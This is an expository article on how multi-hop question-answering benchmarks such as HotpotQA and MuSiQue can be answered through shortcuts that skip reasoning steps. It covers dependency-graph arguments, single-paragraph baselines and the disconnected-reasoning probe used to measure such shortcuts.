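# Shortcut Solutions in Multi-Hop Question Answering and Whether Dependency Between Hops Blocks Them

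## What multi-hop questions are and how they can be answered without the hops

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task that requires a system to combine two or more facts, usually from different documents, to answer one question. Researchers use it to test whether a language model can reason in steps, using the result of one step in a later one. Current models answer most of the questions correctly. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max had a mean accuracy of 81% on HotpotQA, 87% on MuSiQue and 89% on 2WikiMultihopQA, three widely used datasets. These scores don't measure how much multi-step reasoning the models did, because many of the questions can be answered without one of the steps.

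### Hops, bridge entities and dependency graphs

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) splits a simple multi-hop question, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", into two single-fact questions, or hops. The first is "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma), and the second is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Sam Nujoma is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links one hop to the next. His name doesn't appear in the original question, so a reader has to find it before forming the second question.

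A dependency graph shows this as a diagram, with one node for each hop and an arrow from one hop to another wherever the second needs the first one's answer. The Namibia question has two nodes and one arrow. A longer example from the same dataset asks when Napoleon occupied the city in which the mother of the woman who introduced Louis XVI style at court had died. It unpacks from the inside out:

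1. Who brought Louis XVI style to the court? Marie Antoinette.
2. Who was Marie Antoinette's mother? Maria Theresa.
3. In what city did Maria Theresa die? Vienna.
4. When did Napoleon occupy Vienna? 1805.

That makes four nodes in a line, with three arrows and three bridge entities. A mistake at hop 1 should make the later answers wrong too, since a different woman has a different mother, who probably died in a different city.

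Some graphs branch, as in another MuSiQue question, which asks how many Germans live in the colonial holding on Aruba's continent that Prazeres's country governed. The first two hops, which can be done in either order, find the continent (South America) and the country (Portugal). The third hop needs both answers to identify Brazil, and the fourth looks up the number of Germans there.

Each hop normally has a supporting passage, which is a passage that the dataset's makers have marked as holding the fact for that hop. The other passages are distractors. MuSiQue supplies 20 paragraphs with each question, so the Namibia question comes with two supporting passages and eighteen distractors. (Usage varies a little. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) uses "hop" for the number of separate texts a reader must draw on, so two inferences from one paragraph would count as a single hop there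 and as two here.)

Comparison questions have no hidden bridge entity. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" The question names both players, so the reader can look up their careers in either order, and only the final comparison needs both results. Some comparison questions can still be answered from one article. The Iron Maiden article alone is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", so Yang, Qi and colleagues preferred to ask whether the two bands come from the same country.

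### Datasets, scores and settings

Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's 112,779 questions from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, most of them joined by a hyperlink. In the dataset's standard form, each question comes with its two supporting paragraphs and eight distractors retrieved by word overlap with the question. The dataset's creators read a sample of 100 questions and judged only 6% answerable from one paragraph, but models that reason over a single paragraph later scored well on the dataset.

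2WikiMultihopQA is larger and was built more mechanically. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated 192,606 questions from templates, using facts from Wikidata (a database of subject, property and object triples) and passages from Wikipedia. Some questions are chains, such as "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?", some are comparisons, and some do both, such as asking which of two films has the older director. MuSiQue was built later, in response to the shortcuts that others had found in HotpotQA.

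The usual score on all three is answer F1, which measures word overlap between the predicted answer and the reference answer. As *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier single-hop dataset, defines it, the scorer drops punctuation and articles, treats each answer as an unordered bag of words, and computes two fractions. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

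F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the model answers "President Barack Obama", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Exact match, a stricter metric, scores that answer 0. But F1 also gives partial credit to wrong answers that share words with the reference. For example, "World's Best Defender" scores 67 against a reference of "World's Best Goalkeeper".

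A score also depends on where the model has to get its facts, and there are three main settings. With supplied passages, the model receives the question and a fixed set of supporting passages and distractors. With memory only, it receives just the question and has to rely on what it learned in training. With open search, it has to find the passages itself. HotpotQA has an open-search version that covers the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million. On questions with a bridge entity, HotpotQA's baseline model fell from 59 F1 with supplied passages to 30 with open search, but on comparisons it fell only from 55 to 51. The question "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" contains the band's name but not Thom Yorke's, so a search using its words will find the band's page more easily than his.

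Much current work uses a setting between supplied passages and open search. For each of the three datasets, *ConRAG* (2026), for example, takes 1,000 questions and pools their supporting passages and distractors into one searchable collection. The collection has 9,811 passages for HotpotQA and 11,656 for MuSiQue, far more than the ten or twenty supplied with a question but far fewer than in Wikipedia.

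### Routes that miss out a hop

A shortcut is any route to the correct answer that skips at least one intended hop. The standard example is a HotpotQA question that Trivedi and colleagues reproduce, about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. The intended first hop identifies the author as Kurt Vonnegut, and the second finds his novel. But the supplied passages mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the title by searching for that description, without identifying who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Trivedi and colleagues contrast this with a question whose passages mention several people best known for some novel, with three possible answers among them, so the reader has to know which author the question means.

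Different passages would fix the Vonnegut question, but not one reported in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019). That question asks for the founder of Kaiser Ventures and adds that he was an American industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. Because Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, the added description isn't needed to find the answer, whatever the distractors contain.

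Sometimes a model can answer a question by looking for the right type of thing, without even a specific description of it. Min and colleagues describe a question about the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve protects. The intended reasoning goes from the reserve to the bonobo, and then to its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten supplied paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can find the answer without using the reserve. Another of their examples is a question about which government post a particular film actress held, and only one actress in the passages held any.

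Word matching is an even cruder shortcut. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) discuss a question about what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The hops run from Kasper to his father, Peter, and then to the title "World's Best Goalkeeper". A model that looks for a sentence containing "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" can find the answer directly, because no distractor has a similar sentence about anyone else. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of HotpotQA's bridge questions by hand and found such a shortcut in 26. Researchers demonstrated the shortcut on small models they had trained for the task. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) suggests that large language models may pick up subtler cues in the text, so removing the obvious keyword matches might not be enough.

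The context may also contain redundant evidence, a passage outside the annotated chain that gives the answer by a shorter path. Jiang and Bansal imagine a distractor stating that Kasper Schmeichel's father won the 1992 vote, which would answer the two-hop question in one sentence. They found no such case in HotpotQA, since a Wikipedia article on one subject rarely goes into detail about another. Ho and colleagues' generator rejects any chain whose first passage already contains the final answer. The risk is therefore small with ten short paragraphs, but it presumably grows with the size of the collection. Tao and colleagues list such unannotated evidence among the main ways to bypass an intended chain.

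The last two kinds of shortcut need no passages. One is recall of the whole answer. If the Namibia question and its answer were both in a model's training text, the model can produce "Hifikepunye Pohamba" as a single memorized response, without first identifying Sam Nujoma. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this by withholding the passages. GPT-4o still gave exactly the right answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions, 35% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 27% of MuSiQue questions. The paper attributes these scores to leakage of the benchmarks into training data, but a model that knows each fact separately and combines them would score the same. Guessing would also produce some correct answers, because about half of 2WikiMultihopQA consists of comparisons, where the choice is usually between two names or between yes and no.

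Fang and colleagues also reworded HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals but left the passages unchanged. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer 40% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 13%. The passages still contained the old answer, so the models could have found it by matching keywords, even though the result looks like memorization.

The other kind of shortcut is an association between the first entity and the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give a model no passages and ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The hops go from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur together in text for reasons unrelated to the Olympics, and a model can answer from that association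 alone. It can do so without having seen the question before, and the association is not the relation the question is about. For a British actor born in the same year, the same shortcut would suggest Britain, which is wrong.

Researchers find signs of such links when they edit a model's stored facts. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes work that traced failed edits to "shortcut neurons", which connect the first entity directly to the last. Changing a fact in the middle of the chain then doesn't change the answer.

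### Skipping a hop and doing it from memory

Suppose two models get the Napoleon question without the passage that names Marie Antoinette's mother. The first model recalls from training that her mother was Maria Theresa, then uses the remaining passages to get to Vienna and 1805. The second finds the only passage in which Napoleon occupies a city and copies the year from it. Both answer 1805, but the first model performed all four hops, taking one fact from an unintended source, while the second skipped three of them.

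People easily confuse skipping a hop with answering it from memory, partly because the same experiment can detect either. Tao and colleagues delete the evidence for one hop and check whether the model still answers correctly, but they caution that a correct answer does not show whether the model used that hop internally. Trivedi and colleagues distinguish the two by setting two conditions for a good question. A strong model should fail at a hop when the hop's wording omits the earlier answer, which tests for skipping. It should also fail when it has the full wording but no passages, which tests for memory.

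Whether answering from memory is a problem depends on the setting. In the memory-only setting, researchers hope to see the model recall 1984 and then the host of the 1984 Olympics, and only going directly from Johansson to the United States is a shortcut. When passages are supplied, the same recall means the test no longer measures reading.

Memory can also help a model without replacing any step. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote reasoning questions on 100 Wikipedia excerpts, then made parallel versions that replaced the real people, places and dates with invented ones. Models scored up to 15.7 points lower on the invented versions. But they rarely answered an invented question with the real-world answer, which they should often have done if they had been reciting stored answers. Not all of the questions are multi-hop, but the result suggests that models can benefit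 from familiar material without skipping a step.

Both problems make a benchmark score a less reliable predictor of how a model will do on other material, such as a company's internal files. A model that skips hops will fail there as soon as two candidates fit the description. A model that fills in hops from memory may be good at combining facts and still fail, because it wasn't trained on those files. The two problems also need different fixes. Adding two more satirical novelists to the Vonnegut passages stops a model from skipping the first hop, but not from recalling who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Giving every person and book an invented name prevents that recall but leaves the shortcut, because the renamed author is still the only satirist in the passages.

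## Why making each hop depend on the last should prevent shortcuts

A model can answer the last hop of the Vonnegut question without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The obvious remedy is to write questions whose last hop can't be answered without the earlier answers. Trivedi and colleagues support this remedy with a short argument from probability. The argument explains well when a shortcut helps a model, but it is weaker evidence that a particular question has no shortcut, because its key quantities depend on the model.

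### Connected reasoning

Trivedi and colleagues want questions that force connected reasoning, meaning that a model can answer each hop correctly only with the answers to all the hops it depends on. This sets one requirement for each arrow in a dependency graph. Deleting the earlier answer from the wording of the later hop tests whether the remaining words still lead to the right answer. The second Namibia hop becomes "Who succeeded ___?", and the arrow holds only if a model can no longer settle on Hifikepunye Pohamba. In the question about Germans in a Portuguese colonial holding, two arrows lead into the third hop, so it needs two checks. Angola fits as well as Brazil if the continent is deleted, and so does Suriname if the country is deleted.

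Every hop has to depend on the one before it, because otherwise a model can join the chain in the middle. Suppose the passages for the Napoleon question mention only one city where someone's mother died. A model can then find Vienna without identifying Marie Antoinette or Maria Theresa, and do the last hop properly from there.

An earlier definition, from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, didn't specify the order in which facts must be connected. It required only that information from at least one supporting fact affect how a model selects and uses the others. Their example question is which country gained independence when the Cold War started. A reader can find that the Cold War started in 1947 and then look for a country that gained independence that year, or start from India's independence and look for what began that year. Both count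 as connected. They presented this as a minimum requirement because they thought it hard to define precisely what combining facts properly means.

### The full chain against the last hop alone

Let p be the probability that a model answers a hop correctly when it has the earlier answers, and let r be the probability that it does so without them. If successes at different hops are independent, the model completes a chain of k hops with probability at most p^k, because it also has to work out what the hops are. A model that ignores everything except the last hop succeeds with probability up to r, however long the chain is.

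With p = 0.9, the full chain succeeds with probability 0.81 for two hops, 0.73 for three and 0.66 for four. A shortcut with r = 0.7 is therefore worse than the full chain at two and three hops but better at four. The crossing point is where k equals log r / log p, and it moves a long way as p changes:

| Accuracy per hop (p) | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Longest chain that still beats r = 0.7 |
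|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | none with two or more hops |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 3 hops |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 35 hops |

Adding hops to make a test of reasoning more demanding therefore also makes shortcuts more advantageous, unless the question writer lowers r as well. Trivedi and colleagues aim for an r far below p, and in particular below p^k, so that models do better by performing every hop. Training on such a dataset should then favor performing every hop, since training reinforces whatever produces correct answers. A general-purpose model that has never trained on the dataset doesn't get this pressure, though r still affects how much a correct answer tells us about it.

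A high score is good evidence of multi-step reasoning only when r, the shortcut's success rate, is close to zero. Getting r below p^k, the chance of completing all k hops correctly, isn't enough. At two hops, r = 0.7 meets that target, but a model that always skipped the first hop would still score 70%. A model can also use both routes. If it could tell when its four-hop chain had failed and then used an independent shortcut, it would succeed with probability 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.7, or about 0.9.

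Trivedi and colleagues trained one system to split each question into hops and answer them in order. On MuSiQue, it scored 57.9 F1 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. A second model, which read the question and all the passages and answered in one go, scored around 42 whatever the number of hops. As predicted, the step-by-step system did better on two-hop and three-hop questions and worse on four-hop ones. If F1 is treated loosely as a probability, its two-hop score implies a success rate of p = 0.761 per hop, which predicts 44 for three hops and 34 for four.

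A model that did only the last hop would produce the same flat score, but the score doesn't prove that the second model worked that way. Some of the step-by-step system's errors also came from splitting the questions badly, since it gained 9.4 F1 points when the researchers supplied the correct hops.

### What makes the last hop guessable

The most obvious factor is the number of plausible answers. If the passages contain n equally likely candidates, a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/n. Min and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA bridge questions by hand and found 35 that a reader could answer in one hop because the distractors were weak. In most of these, the passages contained only one possible answer of the right type.

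Adding passages helps less than 1/n would suggest. Min and colleagues' model, which reads each paragraph separately and so can't connect two of them, scored 67 F1 with the usual ten paragraphs. It still scored 53 with 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two supporting ones. Presumably most of the extra paragraphs contained no plausible answer. The number of passages is therefore a poor guide to r unless they contain plausible wrong answers.

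The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Min and colleagues cut each question to about five words, starting from its question word. The question about the actress would become "What government position was held". Their single-paragraph model still scored 52 F1, mostly by using the rough type of answer the question called for. In another 26 of the 100 bridge questions, part of the wording was enough to identify the answer, as in the question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures.

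The third influence is what the model already knows. A model that knows some European history can narrow "When did Napoleon occupy ___?" to a few years, even if it has never seen the question. Question writers can change the wording and choose the passages, but they have much less control over the model's knowledge, which varies from model to model.

### When hops succeed or fail together

In practice, success at one hop usually depends on success at the others, although Trivedi and colleagues assume independence for simplicity. The models tested in *ERBench* (2024), a benchmark for factual errors, gave a correct rationale for a hop significantly more often when their rationale for the previous hop was correct. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of long reasoning traces, found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a mistaken one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing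 Returns* (2025), earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, except in the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering.

The formula p^k can still hold under this kind of dependence if p means the accuracy at a hop when all earlier hops were correct. A mistake at hop 3 that follows a mistake at hop 2 usually makes no difference, because the chain has already failed. The probability of completing the chain is the product of each hop's success rate when all the earlier hops have succeeded, whatever the dependence between hops. *PRISMA* (2026), which describes a multi-hop search system, sets out this calculation for finding passages and notes that it reduces to a simple power if the rate is the same at every hop.

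Shared difficulty is more of a problem, because p is usually an average over many questions. Suppose half the questions are about famous subjects, where a model gets every hop right, and half are about obscure ones, where it gets 80% of hops right. The average is still 0.9, but the model completes four-hop chains with probability (1 + 0.8^4)/2, or 0.705. That is slightly better than the shortcut that won under independence. With no assumption about dependence, four hops that each succeed 90% of the time could all succeed on as few as 60% of questions, if each failure fell on a different question, or as many as 90%, if the failures all fell on the same ones.

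Models can also recover from mistakes, which is partly why *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats the same formula as only a baseline for long tasks. For example, a model that wrongly places Maria Theresa's death in Prague may find no passage about Napoleon occupying Prague and go back to check.

It is possible to compare the formula with real scores using data from Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*. They wrote 967 four-hop questions, each with four answer options and no passages, and also tested the hops one at a time, supplying the correct earlier answers. Multiplying the four single-hop accuracies gives the score that independence would predict:

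| Model | Predicted, answering directly (%) | Actual (%) | Predicted, writing out steps (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.7 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.5 | 44.9 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

The actual scores all match or exceed the predictions. Shared difficulty, shortcuts, or guessing could each explain the excess. If GPT-5.4 guessed among the four options whenever its written chain failed, it would score about 75%, which is higher than its actual score. These totals therefore can't distinguish between these explanations.

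The formula estimates the total score reasonably well but doesn't explain well how models reach it. Averaged over the models Gu and colleagues tested, direct answers were correct on only about 60% of the questions for which a model got all four single hops right. Models must also have answered many questions correctly despite failing one of the hops, because otherwise their total scores would be lower.

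The hops also differed in difficulty. When GPT-5.4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy was between 93% and 96% on the first three hops and 80% on the last. A hard last hop lowers accuracy whether a model works through every hop or takes a shortcut, since a model is unlikely to do better on that hop without the earlier answers than with them.

### Three senses of "needs the hop"

Saying that a question needs a hop can mean three things. It can be a logical claim about the question alone, that it refers to something only the hop identifies. It can be a textual claim about the question and its passages, that the supplied text gives no other way to find the answer. Or it can be a behavioral claim that a particular model fails without the hop.

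Even when a question logically requires a hop, the text may let a reader skip it. The Kasper Schmeichel question logically requires a hop from son to father, but the one-sentence distractor that Jiang and Bansal imagined would answer it without naming the father. This is why Min and colleagues call multi-hop reasoning a property of both the question and the evidence. Their question about the actress's government post takes one hop with the ten supplied paragraphs, but it may take two with all of Wikipedia, which includes many actresses who held such posts.

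Neither of these guarantees that a model will fail without the hop's passage, because it may have learned the missing fact in training, as with Marie Antoinette's mother. Failure without the passage doesn't establish either of them, because a weak model may have failed to find another available route to the answer.

Tao and colleagues similarly distinguish conceptual from behavioral necessity. A hop is conceptually necessary if removing its evidence leaves no sufficient path to the answer in the context. It is behaviorally necessary for a model if the model answers correctly with the full context but incorrectly without that evidence. They point out that a hop can be conceptually necessary without being behaviorally necessary. In practice, three 2026 models kept most of their correct MuSiQue answers when the evidence for one hop was removed.

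Conceptual necessity is arguably looser than the textual claim above. Without the passage that links Vonnegut to *Armageddon in Retrospect*, no chain of facts in the context establishes which novel the question means. The presence of only one satirical novel suggests which one is meant but doesn't prove it, so the hop can be conceptually necessary even though the shortcut still works.

### Why a certificate depends on the model

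Only the behavioral claim is easy to test automatically, so researchers use a model to certify the dependency. Trivedi and colleagues define their condition for a good question in terms of "a strong trained model", and used Longformer, a language model from 2020, to filter MuSiQue. If a model reliably answers a hop without the earlier answer, the dependency is broken. But a failure doesn't prove that the dependency holds, because another model, or the same one trained differently, might succeed.

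Even if a single-hop model fails on a set of questions, the same kind of model may do much better on them after retraining. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with paragraphs that their single-paragraph model mistook for answers, and its score fell from 67 to 47 F1. When they retrained it on questions with distractors chosen the same way, its score recovered to 60. The retrained model still couldn't connect two paragraphs, so the new distractors had exploited weaknesses in the original model without removing the single-hop shortcuts.

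MuSiQue has a milder version of the same problem. When Trivedi and colleagues retrained their filtering models on the finished dataset and repeated the check, 21% of the final hops in the validation set no longer passed. Some may have passed the first time by luck. A 2020 paper by Trivedi and colleagues proposes a score for how far a dataset allows cheating, but the score has the same limitation because it uses the strongest model available at the time.

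A stronger model has a higher p, so it has less to gain from skipping hops, but its r may also be higher because it knows more and can pick up fainter clues. Which change matters more is an empirical question. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of how models combine facts internally, found signs that direct recall of the answer has more influence in weaker models and on harder questions. That fits the idea that shortcuts matter most where p^k is low. But a dependency that held for Longformer may not hold for a 2026 model, which may already know the missing fact. A claim that a dataset forces multi-hop reasoning should therefore name the model used to check it, and researchers need to repeat the check as models improve.

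## Tests that show only part of the evidence

A model that can't connect two passages shouldn't be able to answer a question that needs both. If it regularly answers such questions correctly, the questions contain shortcuts. In 2019, two research groups applied this test to HotpotQA and found that models could do well on more than half of it without connecting passages. A year later, Trivedi and colleagues turned the idea into a probe that works on any model. The results are strong evidence that HotpotQA contained shortcuts, but weaker evidence that the leading models of the time relied on them.

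### One paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built their single-paragraph model on the language model BERT. The model reads the question together with one paragraph and picks out the phrase most likely to be the answer. It also produces four scores, for whether the answer is a phrase in the paragraph, is "yes", is "no", or is missing from the paragraph. After doing this separately for all ten paragraphs, it returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest "missing" score. Because it only compares scores across paragraphs, it can't take a name from one and look it up in another.

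Its 67 F1 was close to the best results of the time. In March 2019, the highest score on the list that Min and colleagues compiled was 69.8. DecompRC, a system that splits each question into simpler ones, scored 69.6.

The single-paragraph model scored only 38 F1 with open search, but this doesn't show that open search forces a model to connect passages. Much of the drop came from the search step, which often misses paragraphs about entities that the question doesn't name. When the researchers added the two supporting paragraphs to 500 retrieved ones, the model's score rose from 39 to 53.

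People could also often answer without one of the supporting paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students in natural language processing 200 bridge questions, each with the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors but without the other supporting paragraph. The students scored 82 F1, against 87 for a different group who saw all ten paragraphs. Some students in the first group may have already known the missing facts. For example, the question about an actress's government post asks about the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, and anyone who knows that this was Shirley Temple can do the first hop without reading anything.

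Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. They attributed 61 to weak distractors or redundant wording. Another 8 weren't multi-hop, including one about the release date of a Poison album, which a single sentence provides. Four had wrong or ambiguous answers. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. One of these asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, and its distractors mention several other universities.

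If the students' 200 questions had a similar mix, the students must also have done well on some of this last group, because the other groups add up to only 73%. They may have known the missing fact or guessed between two or three universities.

Comparison questions held up better. Min and colleagues used rules to sort them into three groups:

| Type of comparison | Example | Share of comparisons (%) | Single-paragraph F1 |
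|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both facts | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | 45 | 54 |
| May need both, depending on the passages | Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines? | 36 | 56 |
| Needs one fact | Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | 17 | 71 |

Most of these questions have two possible answers, so the first two scores are close to chance. Since the model averaged 67 over the whole dataset, it must have scored higher than that on bridge questions, whose second hop was supposed to depend on the first. Comparison questions require the results of both lookups, but neither lookup depends on the other. The intended dependency in HotpotQA's bridge questions therefore did little to prevent shortcuts when the passages offered only one plausible answer.

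### One sentence at a time

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their models even further. Their models score each sentence separately against the question and choose the one with the highest score. A choice counts as correct if the sentence contains the answer. They tested a simple version that compresses the question and the sentence before comparing them, and a stronger version that matches them word by word.

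The tests used HotpotQA and WikiHop, an earlier multi-hop dataset of more than 40,000 questions. Each WikiHop question gives an entity and a relation, such as a person and "employer", and the model must choose the answer from a list of candidates. The tests also included SQuAD for comparison, since few of its questions need more than one hop.

| Dataset | Stronger model (%) | Simple model (%) | Random sentence (%) |
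|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57.2 | 45.4 | 5.4 |
| WikiHop | 66.1 | 60.9 | 6.5 |
| SQuAD | 88.0 | 70.0 | 22.1 |

One HotpotQA question asks which city has the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. A model is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group, then find that its head office is in Delhi. But the sentence that mentions Delhi also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find the answer by matching words from the question.

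These percentages probably overstate how many questions a model could answer from one sentence. Finding the right sentence is easier than finding the answer, and some sentences contain several plausible answers. Chen and Durrett say such sentences are a minority in HotpotQA. The models also did clearly better on SQuAD, a single-hop dataset, so the multi-hop datasets were not simply equivalent to single-hop ones.

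In a second experiment, Chen and Durrett trained a model on only the question and the candidate answers. It chose correctly on 59.7% of WikiHop questions, while three published systems that read the passages scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. One reason a model can answer without the passages is that the candidates often differ in type. In one question about a man's employer, only one candidate, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, was an organization that could have employed him.

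HotpotQA normally has no list of candidate answers, but it became just as vulnerable to shortcuts when Chen and Durrett added one. They gave each question nine wrong answers, chosen at random from the entities in its passages. The model without passages then scored 68.0%, and two models with passages scored 68.8% and 70.0%. The stronger of these two architectures scored 76.0% on the same multiple-choice test when trained to find answers in the text instead of choosing from a list. This fits the argument that training reinforces whatever produces correct answers, because a model given a list of candidates can get most of the reward without reading the passages.

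### The disconnected reasoning probe

The models in these experiments were designed without the ability to connect passages, so their scores don't measure how much an ordinary model relied on shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to estimate this for any model if the dataset marks its supporting facts. They test for disconnected reasoning, in which a model reaches the answer by trivially combining its outputs from separate parts of the evidence, where no single part contains all the supporting facts.

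The probe has four steps:

1. Divide the supporting facts into two groups, with at least one fact in each.
2. Run the model twice, first without one group and then without the other. The distractors stay in both times.
3. Combine the two outputs by a fixed rule that involves no further reading.
4. Compare the result with the correct answer.

Each question has a context C and a set of supporting facts F, which the probe divides into F₁ and F₂. The model reads C \ F₂ (the context without F₂) and then C \ F₁. It meets the condition for disconnected reasoning if the combined output is correct for at least one division.

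The question about the Cold War and India has two supporting facts, one for each event, so they can be divided in only one way. The first run leaves out the Cold War fact, so the model doesn't have the year it needs. But only one passage mentions a country becoming independent at a particular time, and the model answers "India" with high confidence. The second run leaves out the India fact, and the model gives a different answer with low confidence. The test keeps the answer with the higher confidence, "India", which is correct even though neither run included both facts.

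The probe also covers a second task, identifying the supporting facts, which researchers had treated as a check on whether a model reasons properly. For this task, the probe pools the facts that the model picked in each run. The model can find the India fact in the first run because no other fact is about independence, and the Cold War fact in the second because no other fact is about the Cold War. The pooled facts get a perfect score, even though the model never matched the two years.

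Stronger distractors could change the result. Suppose another passage said that Ghana became independent in 1957. In the first run, the model would have two candidates and need the date of the Cold War to decide between them. A model that had learned the date in training could still answer India, and the probe would wrongly count this as disconnected reasoning.

For longer questions, the probe has to try every way of dividing the facts into two non-empty groups. Since the order of the groups doesn't matter, n facts can be divided in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways. This gives one division for two facts, three for three and seven for four.

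The Napoleon question shows why one division isn't enough. Suppose a model finds Vienna at hop 3 without doing the first two hops, then does hop 4 properly. This shortcut needs the passages for hops 3 and 4 together. Three of the seven divisions keep them in the same group, so the probe will detect the shortcut there. The other four separate them, so the model fails in both runs and appears to need the whole chain. Trivedi and colleagues therefore take the model's best result over all the divisions. The drawback is that longer questions have more divisions, which give the model more chances to be right by luck.

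### Scoring a model and scoring a dataset

Trivedi and colleagues use the probe to measure two things. The first is how much of a particular model's score could come from disconnected reasoning. They train the model on the ordinary dataset, test it on both the ordinary questions and the probe, and keep the lower of its two scores for each question. If the model gets 100 F1 on a question with the full context and 60 on the probe, 60 counts as disconnected reasoning. If it scores 0 with the full context, the question counts as 0, however well the model does on the probe. The average over all questions is the model's DiRe score. They attribute the rest of its ordinary score to combining facts.

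A model might fail on the probe just because it isn't used to contexts with a passage missing, which would make its DiRe score too low. The check for this was to repeat the test after training the model on 1% and then 5% of the probe data, and the results barely changed.

The second measurement, the dataset's DiRe score, is how much of a dataset any model could answer this way. It is the score the strongest available model gets on the probe after training on the probe itself, which lets it learn whatever shortcuts the separated facts allow. A model's DiRe score can't exceed its ordinary score, but a dataset's has no such limit, because it describes the questions rather than how a model trained in the usual way behaves.

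### How much XLNet owed to combining facts

The main model in their experiments was XLNet, a language model from 2019. It scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, of which disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4, leaving 17.5 for combining facts. Their version of HotpotQA's original baseline, a much simpler model, scored 60.2 and had about the same amount left over. By this measure, almost all of XLNet's improvement over the baseline was in disconnected reasoning. On a stricter test that also requires identifying the supporting paragraphs, XLNet gained 14 points over the baseline, but only 3 came from combining facts.

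HotpotQA's DiRe score was 59.8 for answers. Models could identify the supporting facts without connecting them even more easily, scoring up to 91.2 F1 for paragraphs and 75.7 for sentences. Requiring a model to show its evidence therefore did little to prevent shortcuts.

As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the probe on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, like Min and colleagues' model. It scored 67.4 F1 on HotpotQA and almost the same on the probe, as expected of a model that can't combine paragraphs. This confirms that the probe detects a model that never connects facts across paragraphs, but not that a model that always connects them would get a low DiRe score.

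The same check suggests that Trivedi and colleagues' upper estimate of what disconnected reasoning can achieve on the dataset, 59.8, is too low, because the single-paragraph model did better on the probe. That model also came within 4.5 points of the full XLNet on the ordinary questions, so other models may be able to get some of the 17.5 points through shortcuts.

The size of this remainder also depends on the set-up. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2023) applied the probe to XLNet after selecting the most relevant paragraphs for each question. This version scored 76.2 F1, with 25.9 points left for combining facts. In both set-ups, most of XLNet's score could come from disconnected reasoning, but readers shouldn't rely much on the exact figure of 17.5.

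### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

Trivedi and colleagues' remedy relies on a weakness of disconnected reasoning. A model that never used the Cold War fact to find India won't detect that the fact is missing. If it has to name two supporting facts anyway, it may choose India's independence in 1947 and a passage about a war that began in 1950, even though the years don't match. A model that connects the facts should detect that it can't answer the question.

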